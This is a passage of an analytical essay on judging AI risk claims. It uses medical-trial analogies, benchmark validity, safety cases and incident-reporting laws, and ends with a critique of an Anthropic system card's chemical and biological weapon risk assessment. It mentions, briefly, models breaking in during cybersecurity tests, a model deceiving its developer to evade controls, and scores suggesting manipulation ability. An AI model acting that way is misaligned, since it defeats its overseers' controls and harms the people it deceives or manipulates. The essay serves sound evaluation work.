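A companion list, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, has 11 items for published results. It uses blood pressure to show why the setting matters. Across 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in heart disease, strokes and deaths. But those trials don't establish that blood pressure is an equally good surrogate in trials of renal denervation, a procedure that acts on nerves around the kidneys. Similarly, evidence that a score predicts how a chatbot behaves may not apply to an agent that can use the internet.

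Researchers often leave such evidence out. They discussed whether the surrogate was valid in only 37 of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that used one as the main outcome. The new lists would make such omissions easier to spot, but they don't set a minimum standard of validity or require researchers to change a trial's design. An AI version would have the same limits.

#### Does the test measure what its name says?

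Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure, such as reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't show how good developers' own safety tests are.

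One of its examples resembles the problem with case-control studies of cancer tests. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The questions are real, but they don't represent the problems people need to solve.

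*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks borrowed from the social sciences. First, tests of the same ability should give similar results, so different mathematics benchmarks should broadly agree. Second, the pattern of results should distinguish that ability from others. Both checks compare tests with other tests, so a set of hacking benchmarks could pass them and still be a poor guide to how much a model helps real criminals. Construct validity therefore supports the first link, from a score to an ability, and the later links need their own evidence.

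#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The author starts with a main claim, such as "this model won't give novices significant help with a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. This format meets the first two requirements well because the author has to name the links and give evidence for them.

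But a weak assumption can still be hard to spot in a well-organized argument. A safety case for Galleri might have cited survival records for thousands of patients diagnosed at stage II. Those records would be excellent evidence about those patients, but they would not support the stage-shift assumption. Reviewers should therefore check whether the evidence supports the exact claim it is cited for. Whoever writes the safety case should also state what finding would overturn its conclusion.

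#### Incident-reporting laws

Two US state laws help track harm. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

These laws will give researchers some of the outcome data that AI risk models lack. But a list of serious incidents is much less informative than a cancer registry, which aims to record every diagnosis in a known population. To turn incidents into rates, researchers also need to know how many times people used a model in a similar way.

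The laws may also leave out informative near misses. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests might not qualify, yet they led the company to change its estimate of risk. Developers should therefore report such events even when nobody is hurt.

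### One claim from a system card

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes from test results that its safeguards make the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible".

The reasoning starts with a capability threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that could get past DNA manufacturers' checks, and it met all five criteria for only 1 of 10 viruses.

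Anthropic decided that the model may cross the threshold and treated it as if it does, applying filters, access controls and other protections. The table compares the claim with the seven requirements.

| Requirement | What the card provides | What is missing alongside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Name each link | A route from test scores to help for people with basic training, and from safeguards to lower risk | How many people would try, and how often they would get past the safeguards and succeed |
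| State the evidence | Scores, comparisons with experts and doubts about one of the tests | How much a given score raises a novice's chance of making a weapon |
| Vary the assumptions | A cautious assumption that the model crosses the threshold | How the risk would change if the safeguards worked less well |
| Publish a prediction | Score levels that count as notable | A probability or a number of incidents, with a date |
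| Measure an intermediate outcome | Experts' ratings and a planning exercise in which people used the model | Results from a comparison group without the model |
| Track harm | Threat intelligence and rewards for people who report flaws | Counts of attempted misuse, or a plan to publish them |
| Disclose who did the work | A statement that Anthropic ran most of the tests, and the names of several partners | An outside organisation's own estimate of this risk |

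Anthropic refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August 2026 for its reasons for calling the risk low. The system card alone supports the decision to add safeguards much better than it supports that judgment. The tests give good reason to worry about the model's abilities, and a false alarm would do far less harm than a biological attack. But the risk now depends on how well the safeguards work against determined people, which the tests don't measure.

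Anthropic acknowledges some weaknesses in its tests. It plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. The company reasonably called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than human, but a score in that range still isn't reassuring.

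#### A threshold the model did not cross

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, a higher threshold for novel weapons. To cross it, the model would have to replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need. The judgment that the model falls short is reassuring, so it needs stronger evidence than the decision to treat the model as crossing CB-1.

Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, but a third chemist gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The scale fits the threshold well because both refer to world-leading experts, but the chemists' disagreement shows that a score can depend heavily on who gives it.

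A planning exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to an engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best of the generalist teams beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

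This suggests that AI can replace some specialist knowledge, although planning a defence on paper is different from making a weapon, and there were only five teams. No teams worked without AI, so the exercise also can't show how much the model helped. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's remaining weaknesses, including poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would notice. That may be right, but the judgement would be easier to assess if the company had said beforehand what result would count as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

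#### What "low" means

The same series of system cards shows why forecasts need numbers. In June, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text, and corrected the summary two weeks later. In July, Anthropic still cited the "very low" rating for Fable 5, the version for general use. By September, after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests became known, it rated the risk as "low".

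Changing the rating was the right response to new evidence, and it shows how tracking incidents can improve a forecast. But outsiders can't tell how much the estimate changed. "Very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and "low" could be twice as high or a hundred times as high. If Anthropic had published a range of probabilities each time, readers could have judged whether the incidents justified a larger change and whether the new estimate called for stronger safeguards.
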